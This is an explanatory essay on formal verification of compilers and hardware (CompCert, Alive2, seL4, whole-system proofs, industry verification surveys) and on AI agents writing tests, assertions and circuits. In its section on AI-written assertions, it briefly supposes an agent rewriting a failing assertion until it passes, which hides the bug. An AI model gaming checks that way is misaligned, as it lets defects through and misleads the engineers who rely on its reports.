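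Alive2 follows each loop only once, so it misses mistakes that appear only on a later pass. It doesn't look across functions, and its solver often runs out of time on floating-point arithmetic and wide divisions, much as circuit checkers struggle with multipliers. It also works on LLVM's intermediate language, so it can't catch mistakes in the final translation to machine code. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues) extends the method to that step for 64-bit Arm processors.

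A successful check also covers only one program. Lee, Kim and colleagues chose this kind of check in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model* because automatically proving LLVM's memory optimisations correct for all programs was infeasible.

### CompCert: one proof for every program

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that, for every program it compiles without reporting an error, the compiled code's observable behaviour is either one the source program allows or an improvement on one. Replacing undefined behaviour with a definite result counts as an improvement.

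Observable behaviour includes a program's input and output and whether it finishes, but not how much time or memory it uses. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that CompCert will accept a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, each with its own proof of correctness. Each proof covers all programs by building up from small pieces. For `a + b`, it assumes that the compiler has handled `a` and `b` correctly, then shows that the code for adding them is also correct. A proof assistant called Coq (now Rocq) checks all 15 proofs, which would fill hundreds of pages.

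Leroy writes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the practical benefit of verifying a compiler is that safety properties proved about the source also hold for the compiled program. However, programs compiled with CompCert, the verified compiler he describes, run about 10% slower than those compiled with GCC at its first level of optimisation.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith. The optimisation bugs they had found in every other compiler were missing, and by early 2011 they could find no wrong code at all in the version under development. They had found some in earlier versions, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. One example was this line:

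```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The bracket is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1. CompCert treated −1 as a large positive number and returned 0. Its main developer responded to this and similar reports by extending the proof to more of the compiler's front end.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined CompCert's trusted base:

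| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong | What people had found |
|---|---|---|
| Coq | It accepts a false proof | About one critical bug a year in Coq, but no resulting bug in CompCert |
| Translation of the proved code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language | The compiler that runs differs from the one in the proof | No known case of wrong code |
| CompCert's reading of C | It differs from the standard | A few rare cases, including an array with three bytes instead of four |
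| Printing of the final assembly code | The printed instruction is the wrong one | Most of the bugs |

The bugs in the last row were often simple. A modified version of CompCert printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result. Hardly any programs use that instruction, so the mistake went unnoticed until someone compiled random programs. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic tests for this part of the compiler. They think researchers focus too much on exotic risks in the proof system, which had caused none of the known bugs.

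### The 101st element

A perfect compiler can still surprise programmers who misunderstand the language. In this function, the array a has 100 elements, which C numbers from 0 to 99:

```
int get(unsigned i) {
    int v = a[i];
    if (i >= 100) return 0;
    return v;
}
```

The programmer expects `get(100)` to read a meaningless value from beyond the end of the array and then throw it away. But in C, reading the 101st element is undefined behavior. The compiler can therefore treat i as less than 100 from the second line onwards and delete the safety check as redundant. `get(100)` may then return whatever is next to the array in memory.

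The shortened function refines the original, so it is consistent with CompCert's theorem, and a refinement checker should accept it. The programmer can fix the problem by moving the check above the read.

Yang and colleagues mention a case from Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely. During a routine clean-up, programmers introduced the expression `1<<32`, which is undefined for 32-bit integers, so the compiler was allowed to generate any code for it. The compiler turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

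Proofs can rest on conflicting assumptions about the language in the same way, a problem that Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, discusses in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*. Suppose one person proves a program correct assuming that reading the 101st element gives a safe default value, and another proves a compiler correct assuming that such a read is undefined. Both proofs are valid, but the compiled program can still fail.

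This concern affected seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification. Monniaux and Boulmé quote its lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who preferred checking GCC's output to using CompCert because nobody could be certain that CompCert's proof and seL4's made the same assumptions about C. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) announced that seL4's proof now covered the machine code on RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions.

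### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the extreme case of misplaced trust in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a back door that accepted a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source could have seen this, so he made a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it added both changes to the copy. Thompson could then restore the original source, and every new compiler would still contain both changes even though neither its source nor the login program's showed any sign of the back door.

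Random tests would almost certainly miss such a back door. Translation validation could find it, because the compiled login program accepts a password that its source rejects. But the compromised compiler might also have compiled the validator. A proof like CompCert's doesn't rule out the attack either, because the proof is about the compiler's source, which another compiler has to turn into a working program.

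A proof about the machine code itself removes the need to trust the compiler that produced it. Without such a proof, a compromised compiler is one of the remaining risks, according to microkerneldude. Even with such a proof, some trust is still necessary, because the program that checks the proof is also machine code that a compiler produced.

### Proving the whole system at once

Chlipala argues that people can trust fewer specifications if they prove more of the system. A system that runs a single application might need three proofs:

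- The application, run according to the rules of its programming language, meets its specification.
- The compiled code does only what those rules allow.
- The processor, run on that code, does only what the rules for its instructions allow.

If all three proofs use exactly the same rules, they combine into one theorem, that the processor running the compiled application meets the application's specification. The rules of the language and of the instructions are used only in the theorem's proof and don't appear in its statement, so an auditor doesn't have to read them, although they may be far longer than the specification.

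Suppose someone mistakenly defines the language's + as subtraction. A normal compiler translates + into an addition instruction, so the compiler's proof will fail. If the compiler has the same mistake and subtracts, its proof will succeed, but the application's proof will fail wherever the program needs a sum. If every proof succeeds, the mistake makes no difference to what the theorem covers.

The same reasoning settles the dispute about the 101st element. If the application's proof relies on a default value, the shared rules must include that value, and the compiler's proof will fail unless the compiled code returns it.

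The Pentium's RTL was one of these intermediate specifications, but Intel had proved only that the layer below matched it. An attempt to prove that the RTL did arithmetic correctly would have failed at the missing table entries.

In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on a controller that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network commands. They first built it from a commercial RISC-V chip and C code compiled with GCC. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written inside Coq, and showed that each replacement worked with the original version of the other part.

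The proof in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor. The paper calls it the first such proof for a realistic embedded system, meaning a small computer built into a device. Earlier projects had made the task easier, for instance by inventing simpler instructions or unrealistic ways of handling input and output. According to *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021), only a few other projects had proved both the hardware and the complete software of a system correct.

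A later project proved the software of a garage-door opener that obeys only the holder of a secret key.

### What such a proof costs, and what it leaves out

A light bulb and a garage door are small results for research that Erbsen, in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, describes as taking several people several years.

AI agents have since made proofs of this kind much easier to write. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each of xv6's 6,657 lines of code. Agents helped to write the proofs and the intermediate specifications, while the two researchers planned the work in detail and gave instructions about three times as long as their paper. They didn't have to read the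 proofs, because Rocq checked them.

They also left the compiler out of the trusted base by proving the theorem about the finished machine code. But they didn't verify a processor, so their proof relies on a published formal description of RISC-V and their own model of the memory and devices. They found a bug in the RISC-V description, which is the kind of bottom specification that people still have to get right, and 11 bugs in xv6.

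Even a proof that includes the processor has to stop somewhere. The lightbulb's proof stops at a description of digital hardware, so it doesn't cover an overheating chip, an electrical fault like the 386's, or a broken bulb.

The specification at the top also depends on people. If it swapped "on" and "off", as the mistyped selector swapped a and b, the proof would still succeed, but the light would do the opposite of what its owner wanted. Chlipala, who also hopes to apply the argument to AI systems, accepts that getting this specification right will remain difficult.

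Omissions in a specification are harder to spot than swaps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or a few listed error messages. Their theorem doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. It also doesn't require the system to print anything, so an operating system that froze at start-up would satisfy it. To check that xv6 does respond, they suggest running it and typing the command.

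## Where did engineers' work go once the lower layers were automated?

Much of the engineers' work moved up to the RTL. They no longer had to test the gates, but they still had to find the mistakes in the RTL, and each new generation of chips had more RTL. Gelsinger and colleagues report that after equivalence checking had become routine, simulating RTL still took more than 80% of Intel's computing resources for design.

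According to Darringer and colleagues, IBM's standard by 2000 was to find more than 96% of logic problems before the hardware existed, up from 84% on the 3081. That left fewer than four of every 100 problems in the finished chip, instead of 16. But a design with four times as many problems could still leave about 16, and one serious problem is enough to make a company manufacture the chip again.

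### Half of a project's time

The best-known figures on this work come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, has run with Wilson Research Group since 2007. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* covers 604 people. Of these, 320 work on chips whose circuits are fixed at the factory, and 284 work on FPGAs, which engineers configure after manufacture.

Verification Academy, Siemens's training site, reports that 320 chip engineers estimated that verification took 49% of project time on average. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* notes that the average was 53% in 2018 and had hardly changed since 2012.

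Staffing changed more. Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, a post on the 2022 survey, says the number of verification engineers on a project grew by 6.2% a year from 2007 to 2022, compared with 2.7% for designers. At those rates, verification teams grew to about 2.5 times their 2007 size and design teams to about 1.5 times. By 2022 a typical project had one verification engineer for each designer, and processor projects often had five for each designer.

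Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification. If a project has as many verification engineers as designers, and the verification engineers do nothing else, verification takes about three-quarters of their combined time. SemiWiki reports that debugging took 47% of verification time in the 2022 survey.

### Why fewer chips work first time

The survey also asks how many times a company had to manufacture a chip before it was ready for production. Each extra round is called a respin. For about 20 years, roughly 30% of projects needed no respin, but the share has since fallen sharply:

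| Survey | How respondents were found | Chips right first time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Industry lists | 32% |
| 2022 | Industry lists | 24% |
| 2024 | Sample provider | 14.4% |
| 2026 | Sample provider | 5% |

The 2020 figure comes from a Siemens executive whom Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, quotes.

Some of the fall may be due to a change in who answered the survey. Up to 2022, Siemens recruited respondents from industry lists that included Verification Academy's members. Since 2024, an outside company has supplied respondents and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore advises caution when comparing exact values from before and after the change.

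The fall from 14.4% to 5% is better evidence because both surveys recruited in the same way. It's also too large to be due to chance, although 5% of 320 is only 16 people. But unusually many respondents to the 2026 survey work on processors and AI accelerators, which are probably harder than average to get right.

Respins also don't always mean the checking was poor. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that expects a respin has less reason to delay the first version until it is perfect.

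Logic and functional flaws are the leading cause of respins. Siemens EDA's *Part 12* says that in 2022 respondents blamed these flaws mostly on design errors, and that many engineers and managers also complained of changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications. Schirrmeister says that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey resulted from design errors caused by specification changes. Schirrmeister may have combined two categories, because Siemens discusses design errors and specification problems separately.

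In 2026, respondents also named firmware, security, power and timing. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) doesn't establish any single cause for the fall, according to Harry Foster, who leads the study. The survey shows what engineers think went wrong, but nobody has checked their answers against the projects' records.

### What verification engineers write

Suppose two parts of a chip share a memory, and a circuit called an arbiter decides which of them can use it. The specification requires the arbiter to grant every request within three clock ticks and never to grant both parts access at once.

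A verification engineer starts with a test plan, which lists the behaviours to check, how to trigger each one and what should happen. For the arbiter, the list might include A requesting access alone, A and B requesting access on the same tick, and a reset arriving while a request is waiting.

The engineer also turns parts of the specification into assertions, which are exact statements that a machine can check:

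```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
    req_a |-> ##[1:3] gnt_a);

assert property (@(posedge clk) !(gnt_a && gnt_b));
```

The first assertion means that if `req_a` is 1 at a clock tick, `gnt_a` must be 1 at one of the next three ticks, unless there is a reset. The second means that the two grants are never 1 at the same time. A simulator can check these during every test, and a formal tool can try to prove them for all inputs. Neither assertion forbids the arbiter from granting A access when A hasn't requested it, so the engineer has to think of that case too. On a real chip, the requirements are also scattered across text, tables and timing diagrams (*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, 2026).

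Most tests use random inputs. Constraints limit these to inputs the design has to handle, for example by ruling out requests during a reset. A constraint that is too strict can stop the tests from ever reaching a bug.

To check whether the outputs are right, engineers often write an independent reference model, a program that predicts the correct outputs from the same inputs. IBM's Genesys, which generated test programs for processors, relied on a model of what each instruction should do. For the Power4 processor, IBM's engineers had an executable model a year before the RTL, so the verification team could start early.

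Tests can't try everything, so engineers set coverage goals. Code coverage measures which lines and branches of the RTL have run. Functional coverage counts situations that engineers have listed, such as units A and B requesting memory at the same time. Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, repeats a long-standing warning that coverage shows only that a test reached a state, not that the data was correct. A test in which A and B request memory together counts towards the goal even if nothing checks which unit got it.

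Some goals aren't worth meeting. If the arbiter's code supports a third unit that this chip doesn't have, the lines for that unit will never run. An engineer can issue a waiver, a recorded decision to leave them uncovered. Waivers can be wrong, because people misjudge what can happen, as the Pentium's designers apparently did with their division table.

Finally, someone has to sign off the design as ready for the factory. They weigh the waivers, how fast new bugs are turning up, and the costs of a delay and of a respin. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that still fail after the team has met its coverage goals and proved its assertions, because parts of the system interact in ways that nobody wrote down.

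### Why someone else writes the tests

A designer who misreads the specification and then writes the tests will probably make the same mistake in the design and the tests, so the tests will pass. Chip companies therefore often ask a different engineer to write the tests and the reference model from the specification, without copying the RTL. If the two engineers read a sentence differently, a test fails and they have to find out who is right.

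This doesn't help if they misread it in the same way. Suppose the arbiter's signals look like this:

| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `req_a` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `gnt_a` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The specification leaves unclear whether A has made one request that lasted two ticks or two separate requests. Suppose its author meant two requests, but both engineers assume one. The arbiter gives one grant, which matches the reference model. The assertion also passes, because the grant at tick 3 is within three ticks of both tick 1 and tick 2. The tests can meet every coverage goal, and the manufactured chip will still give A one grant instead of two.

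The engineers could have asked the author, but neither had a reason to, because the sentence seemed clear to both of them.

The same risk arises if one AI model writes both the design and its tests. In *Spec2Cov* (2026), a language model writes the first tests from the specification alone and sees the design's code only when it starts filling gaps in coverage. The model therefore can't copy the designer's mistakes into those first tests, but it may still interpret an ambiguous sentence the way the designer did.

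### What AI tools can already do

In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents report using some form of AI beyond trials, mainly for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. Only 9% describe it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% figure doesn't show how many teams use language models.

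Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, tested how much of the job AI agents can do alone. They gave each agent 95 designs to verify, one at a time. The agent received a specification and could run the design but not read its RTL. It had to write a test plan, a reference model and a full set of tests. Qian and colleagues then ran the tests on the correct design and on ten versions with planted bugs. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement on 20 designs:

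| Requirement | Designs on which the best agent met it (out of 95) |
|---|---|
| The tests compile | 95 |
| They accept the correct design | 90 |
| The reference model predicts every output | 67 |
| The tests catch all ten planted bugs | 53 |
| They reach 90% on four kinds of code coverage | 35 |
| All of the above | 20 |

This is a strict standard, and the agent also had to work without seeing its coverage scores, which engineers normally use to decide what to test next. It caught 86% of the planted bugs on average and took about 16 minutes per design.

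Vedantam's agent did see its coverage. It wrote tests for three small designs whose existing tests met 67% to 92% of their functional coverage goals, and it reached 100% in all 12 runs that Vedantam counted. That count excludes some runs that stalled, apparently because of notes left over from earlier sessions. Vedantam checked the data in only one of the agent's tests.

DVBench was also easier than real work because the agents could run a design known to be correct and adjust their reference models to match it. On a real project, the design may have bugs, and a model adjusted to match it would copy them.

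The best agent's tests accepted the correct design in 90 cases, but in 26 of those its reference model made wrong predictions when Qian and colleagues supplied other inputs. The agent had written both the model and the tests, so the tests could miss the cases that the model got wrong.

Many of the planted bugs survived because the tests weren't targeted enough. One design had to recognise a 32-bit network address. The agent tested it with wrong addresses, but none had the same last 16 bits as the right one, so a faulty design that compared only those 16 bits would have passed.

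AI-written assertions have a different weakness, which is that they can be true of the design but contradict the specification. *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) examined 281 of them, and a formal tool proved 152 true of the design. A language model then compared each assertion with the specification and judged that 46 of the 152 contradicted it. An assertion can also be true but useless, such as one in the paper that requires the clock to have a known value at the moment it rises, which it always does.

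The figure of 46 is rough because the judge also made mistakes. It marked 23 assertions as supported by the specification even though they were false for a design known to be correct.

Proofs can help an agent improve its assertions. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes an agent that revises its assertions after each of up to three rounds of results from a formal tool. But a failed proof shows only that the assertion and the design do not match. If an arbiter loses a request, a correct assertion will fail, and an agent that rewrites the assertion until it passes will hide the bug.

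### Is this labour or intent?

People might still do this work because only they know what they want, or because software can't do it yet. One way to tell which is to check whether the written specification determines the correct result.

Anyone who understands that the whole 32-bit address matters can usually work out that they should test one with the right last 16 bits. Much of debugging and meeting coverage goals is similar. This is skilled labour, and better software can take over more of it. DVBench mostly measures this labour, because human experts had completed the specifications before the agents started.

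The specification is ambiguous about whether A made one request or two. A better AI model might notice this and make a sensible guess from similar chips, but it would still have to ask someone to be sure. *Formal Verification First*, a sponsored article in Semiconductor Engineering by the verification company Axiomise, argues that only engineers, not AI, can define intent. But a verification engineer who didn't write the specification also has to ask whoever decided what A should be able to do.

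Such gaps may be common. Imperial and Zheng's judge found that the specification neither supported nor contradicted 114 of the 281 assertions (41%). They assume these assertions concern details such as timing and reset behaviour. The specification's writers may have deliberately left some of these to the designer, but someone still has to decide which details matter.

Waivers and sign-off also depend on things a specification rarely contains. An AI tool could estimate the chance that an untested case will cause a failure, but the company has to decide whether to accept that risk or delay the chip.

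## Why do people still write register-level code and source code?

Verification engineers would have less RTL to check if designers could describe what a chip should compute and let software choose the registers. Researchers have worked on this since the late 1970s, and companies have sold tools for it since the 1990s (Azadi, Rigge and colleagues, 2026, *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis*). The tools caught on for some kinds of chip, but processor designers kept writing RTL. In software, languages such as SQL let people work at a higher level for particular jobs, but most programs still exist as source code, even at companies where AI now writes most of it.

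### What a designer decides in RTL

In *Tutorial* (1996), Richard Rudell, who had helped to write Berkeley's MIS, explained the difference between RTL and behavioural descriptions. In RTL, the designer decides where the storage elements go, and software works out the gates between them. In a behavioural description, the designer gives only an algorithm, and software also decides what happens on each clock tick and which values to store.

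Suppose the algorithm is this line of C:

```
y = a*b + c*d;
```

A circuit with two multipliers can calculate y in one tick. A circuit with one multiplier is smaller but needs two ticks and a register, t, for the intermediate result:

| Tick | Two multipliers | One multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y = a × b + c × d | t = a × b |
| 2 | | y = t + c × d |

An RTL designer has to choose one of these circuits and write it out. High-level synthesis, the current name for behavioural synthesis, automates the choice within limits the designer sets on speed and size. According to *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018), it also generates the control logic and the connections to the rest of the system.

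### How RTL mixes intent with implementation

IBM designed its early hardware languages to ignore the physical structure of the circuit. Darringer and colleagues say that designers started adding structural details to "steer" synthesis once software began to generate gates from the code.

These two lines of RTL show what steering can look like:

```
assign y = s ? (a + b) : (a + c);
assign y = a + (s ? b : c);
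```

Both lines add a to b if s is 1 and to c otherwise. A literal translation of the top line has two adders followed by a selector, while the bottom line needs only a selector and one adder. The larger circuit is faster if s arrives late, because both sums are ready by then. A designer who knows that s arrives late might write the top line for that reason. A later reader can't tell whether the extra adder matters.

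By 2000, Darringer and colleagues were complaining that models in hardware languages "fail at capturing a designer's real intent". *Formal Techniques for SystemC Verification* (Vardi, 2007) describes how this makes test failures hard to diagnose. The plan for a processor's internal organisation, or microarchitecture, is usually an English document, so the register-level code (RTL) is both the first exact version of the plan and its implementation. When a test fails, engineers can't immediately tell whether the plan is wrong or the RTL departs from it.

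IBM had a separate model of the Power4's microarchitecture, written in C/C++. According to IBM, the model gave its verification team an early start, but Vardi says engineers used it only to estimate performance. IBM's account is probably better informed, though the company had reason to present the project well. Either way, engineers still had to write the RTL.

### Where high-level synthesis caught on

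Synopsys, which had made logic synthesis a commercial success, launched a high-level synthesis tool called Behavioral Compiler in 1994 and later withdrew it. Other companies kept developing such tools. In *The future is High-Level Synthesis* (2011), Dart, who ran a company that sold them, predicted that they would replace RTL as the main starting point for chip design. *DeepV* (2025) described them as established only in certain domains.

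Signal processing is one of these. Engineers who design communications chips usually develop their algorithms in C or MATLAB first, according to *A Case Study on Formal Equivalence Verification* (Raia, Rigano and colleagues, 2024), so the high-level description already exists. Much of the work is regular arithmetic on a steady stream of data, and a delay of a few clock ticks rarely matters if the results keep coming. Video compression is similar. *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's engineers wrote the encoder for YouTube's video chip in C++.

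The results can even beat hand-written RTL. *High-Level Synthesis Case Study* (2014) compared two hardware versions of Memcached, a server program that keeps frequently requested data in memory. The high-level version used fewer resources and responded faster, partly because it was easier to try out different designs. That is only one design, though, and good results usually depend on knowing what hardware the tool will produce. Take this loop:

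```
for (i = 0; i < 8; i++)
    sum = sum + x[i] * w[i];
```

Eight multipliers could do all the multiplications at once, but if x is in a memory that delivers one value per tick, the loop still takes at least eight ticks. To speed it up, the designer has to make the tool spread the values over several memories, which someone programming an ordinary processor rarely thinks about.

*Enabling FPGAs for the Masses* (2014) calls the result "restructured code" and concludes that designing for FPGAs was still a job for hardware engineers or experts in the tools. In *From Pragmas to Partners*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) still describe a lot of manual rewriting, which they hope AI agents will take over. The way the C is written can greatly affect the circuit. In one test in *FPGA-GEN* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an agent's best C version of a circuit needed an estimated 74% fewer clock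 ticks than its starting version, but used 27% more of the FPGA's arithmetic blocks.

### Why processors stayed at RTL

An instruction set describes what each instruction does, as if the processor finished one before starting the next. A tool that translated this description directly would produce a slow processor that ran one instruction at a time. Fast processors overlap many instructions, predict which way a branch will go and start some instructions early. These techniques require decisions about what to do on each clock tick and what to store. High-level synthesis would take over those decisions, which make one processor faster than another.

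Gelsinger and colleagues report that no higher-level synthesis emerged for processors, although Intel's engineers used higher-level models to plan and verify them. Some designers write processors in newer languages such as Clash, which is based on the programming language Haskell. *Low-level optimizations in high-level HDLs* (2026) notes that Clash code can look like input for high-level synthesis but isn't. Clash gives designers a more powerful notation, but they still decide where the registers go.

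Tools for planning whole systems did worse. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Creating Agentic EDA Methodologies*, the industry developed and discarded them in the 1990s and 2000s. One reason was the small market, since only a few architects in each company did this work, and only for a short time. SystemC, a modelling language based on C++, survived from that period, but its models without exact timing have found little use outside high-level synthesis.

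### Why C is harder to compare with RTL

An equivalence checker compares RTL with gates by pairing their registers and checking one clock tick at a time. The C line for y has no registers or clock ticks. In the circuit with one multiplier, t has no counterpart in the C code, and y is correct only after the second tick.

Hu therefore divides the problem into stages. The first matches moments in the circuit to points in the program, and the next matches registers to variables. Both matches are needed before a checker can compare the logic as it would for gates.

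For arithmetic circuits, engineers can often avoid most of the matching. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness, which is code that gives the C and the RTL the same inputs, waits a set number of ticks and compares the outputs. The circuit with one multiplier needs two ticks. It also needs c and d to stay the same until the second tick, when it uses them. If the harness assumes this but the rest of the chip changes them too soon, the proof will succeed even though the chip gives wrong answers.

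No fixed delay works for a processor that runs instructions out of order and discards some after a wrong prediction. Engineers usually require only that the registers visible to programmers end up with the right values. In 2007 Vardi saw no hope of fully proving that a processor's RTL matched a model of its microarchitecture.

Proofs against the instruction set have since become possible for small processors. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proved that one such processor always reads and writes memory as its instruction set requires. The researchers found about 30 bugs, four of which broke a central security guarantee. But the processor does no branch prediction, and they had to find most of the intermediate facts by studying failed proof attempts. Their method checks RTL that people have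 already written and doesn't generate it.

### Arguments for keeping source code

Programmers don't have to choose registers, but four well-known arguments suggest why they still write exact text.

David Parnas resigned from a panel on computing for the US missile-defence programme and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Some people hoped that "automatic programming" would produce the software. Parnas replied that the term had always meant programming in a higher-level language than those available at the time. Someone would still have to write down exactly what the system should do, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to do that. The best reply is that a higher-level language can be a huge improvement, as FORTRAN was. It was automatic programming in Parnas's sense, and it made programming much cheaper. His argument shows that people must write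 something exact, though it doesn't have to resemble today's source code.

Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in English in a late-1970s note, *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*. He wrote that formal notation rules out many kinds of nonsense almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language, and that mathematics advanced when symbols replaced words. English is also easy to misread. "Customers in Leeds and York" normally means customers in either city, but a program that took "and" literally would look for customers in both. People resolve such ambiguities by asking questions, and software that accepts English, as AI models now do, could do the same. It could also translate the request into a formal text for the user to approve. Such a check would answer much of Dijkstra's objection, but only for users who can read the formal text.

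In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks separated the essential difficulty of software, which lies in working out what it should do and how its parts fit together, from accidental difficulties such as awkward languages. If accidental difficulties take up a share a of the work, removing all of them makes programmers faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

Removing accidental work can give a tenfold gain only if it makes up at least 90% of the total, and Brooks thought earlier improvements had already brought its share below that. But people don't have to do all the essential work. Brooks counted design and testing as essential, and AI agents can now do a good deal of both. His argument holds up better for deciding precisely what to build, which he considered the hardest part.

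Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) says that a program's most important product is the understanding its programmers gain. He described a team that extended another team's compiler. The second team had the source code, full documentation and the original team's advice, yet many of their proposals overlooked what the design could already do and would have added clumsy patches. Later programmers, without that advice, buried the design under additions. Naur concluded that documents alone can't pass on this understanding. But programmers regularly take over software whose authors have left, so they can rebuild enough of the understanding to keep a program working, though it often takes a lot of work. His argument also isn't a reason to prefer any particular layer, since FORTRAN programmers could understand their programs thoroughly without knowing which index registers the compiler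 had used.

### Spreadsheets and SQL

Some languages did move people further up, by doing less. SQL, which IBM researchers developed in the 1970s, is for asking questions of databases. This query finds the customers in Leeds or York:

```
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE city = 'Leeds' OR city = 'York';
```

The query doesn't specify how to find the names. The database can read every row or use an index to look up the two cities, and it returns the same names either way. Similarly, spreadsheet users write formulas without specifying the order in which the program recalculates them.

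These languages work partly because they are narrow. SQL queries are built from a small set of operations on tables, so the software can choose among a manageable number of methods its makers know to be equivalent. High-level synthesis has a similar advantage in signal processing. Database developers still sometimes have to add an index or a hint when a query is slow, much as IBM's designers steered synthesis.

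### When did a new layer last?

Four conditions explain much of this history.

**The upper layer has an exact meaning.** An SQL query determines which rows belong in the answer. SystemC, by contrast, had no complete formal definition in 2007, which Vardi considered an obstacle to proving anything about its models. An exact meaning can still allow more than one result. C leaves the order of some operations open, but compiler writers can work out which results are permitted.

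**Automated tools replace manual work when their results are good enough.** Intel's synthesised control logic for the 386 worked so well that the team also used it to replace many of the 286's programmable logic arrays, a more regular kind of circuit. Laning and Zierler's compiler at MIT, however, produced slow programs and won few users.

**People can trace errors in the upper layer.** In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, found a mistake in an influential spreadsheet about government debt. One formula averaged 15 rows instead of 20, leaving out five countries. Herndon could see this in the formula without knowing how the spreadsheet program worked. Errors are harder to trace in high-level synthesis. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensure Equivalence Of Synthesizable C++/SystemC Designs Against Generated/Handwritten RTL*, which promotes a Siemens checker, says that engineers can't connect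 errors in the generated RTL with the original source. Azadi and colleagues add that a small change to the source can transform the RTL. Their tool preserves up to 95% of the structure when a designer makes a late change. IBM's logic synthesis had the same problem with gates, but it mattered less because designers rarely had to debug them.

**Checking the result takes less effort than redoing the work.** In 1996, Rudell saw little hope of an independent proof that behavioural synthesis had produced the right circuit. Some companies couldn't use behavioural synthesis because they allowed only circuit changes that they could verify automatically. A check now exists for signal processing. Raia and colleagues, some of whom work at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, found that formally comparing C with RTL was much faster than the usual simulations. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) warns that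 commercial checkers of this kind need a lot of setup and a good reference model, so they probably save the most time when engineers can reuse both.

These conditions come from the few cases they explain, so they may not fit a new case. They also aren't all strictly necessary. High-level synthesis lasted in signal processing even though its errors are hard to trace, perhaps because designers can run the C and find many of their mistakes before any RTL exists.

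## What do AI agents do in chip design and programming, and what checks them?

AI agents mostly write the existing layers, such as RTL and source code, along with tests and proofs. They haven't yet added a new layer above RTL or source code. How much of this work people can leave to agents depends heavily on how well the output can be checked. An agent that rewrites an existing circuit has that circuit as an exact reference to match, while one that writes RTL from an English document may have only a few tests.

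### Rewriting a circuit at Google

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic evaluators score them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. The circuit multiplies matrices in the TPU, Google's AI chip.

A simpler circuit shows how a bit can be unnecessary. Four 8-bit numbers add up to at most 4 × 255 = 1,020, which fits in 10 bits, but this line of RTL sets aside 12:

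```
wire [11:0] sum = p0 + p1 + p2 + p3;
```

The top two bits are always 0, so a designer can remove them without changing the result. A synthesis tool will often do this automatically, but it has more trouble if the bits are unnecessary only because of something elsewhere on the chip. For example, if the four numbers never exceed 63, their sum fits in 8 bits, but the shorter circuit is correct only while that limit holds.

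Google's engineers set the goal, and AlphaEvolve could change only the circuit's code. The old circuit defined the right output for every input, so an equivalence checker is ideal for verifying the new one. Google DeepMind says the new version had to pass "robust verification methods", and VentureBeat reports that TPU designers also validated it.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that one of AlphaEvolve's circuits was "counterintuitive yet efficient" and had gone into the silicon. Engineers can accept a circuit they find strange if they can check it against an exact reference, as IBM's designer did when LSS's designs beat his, even though he called its diagrams unreadable.

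### Rebuilding games from their machine code

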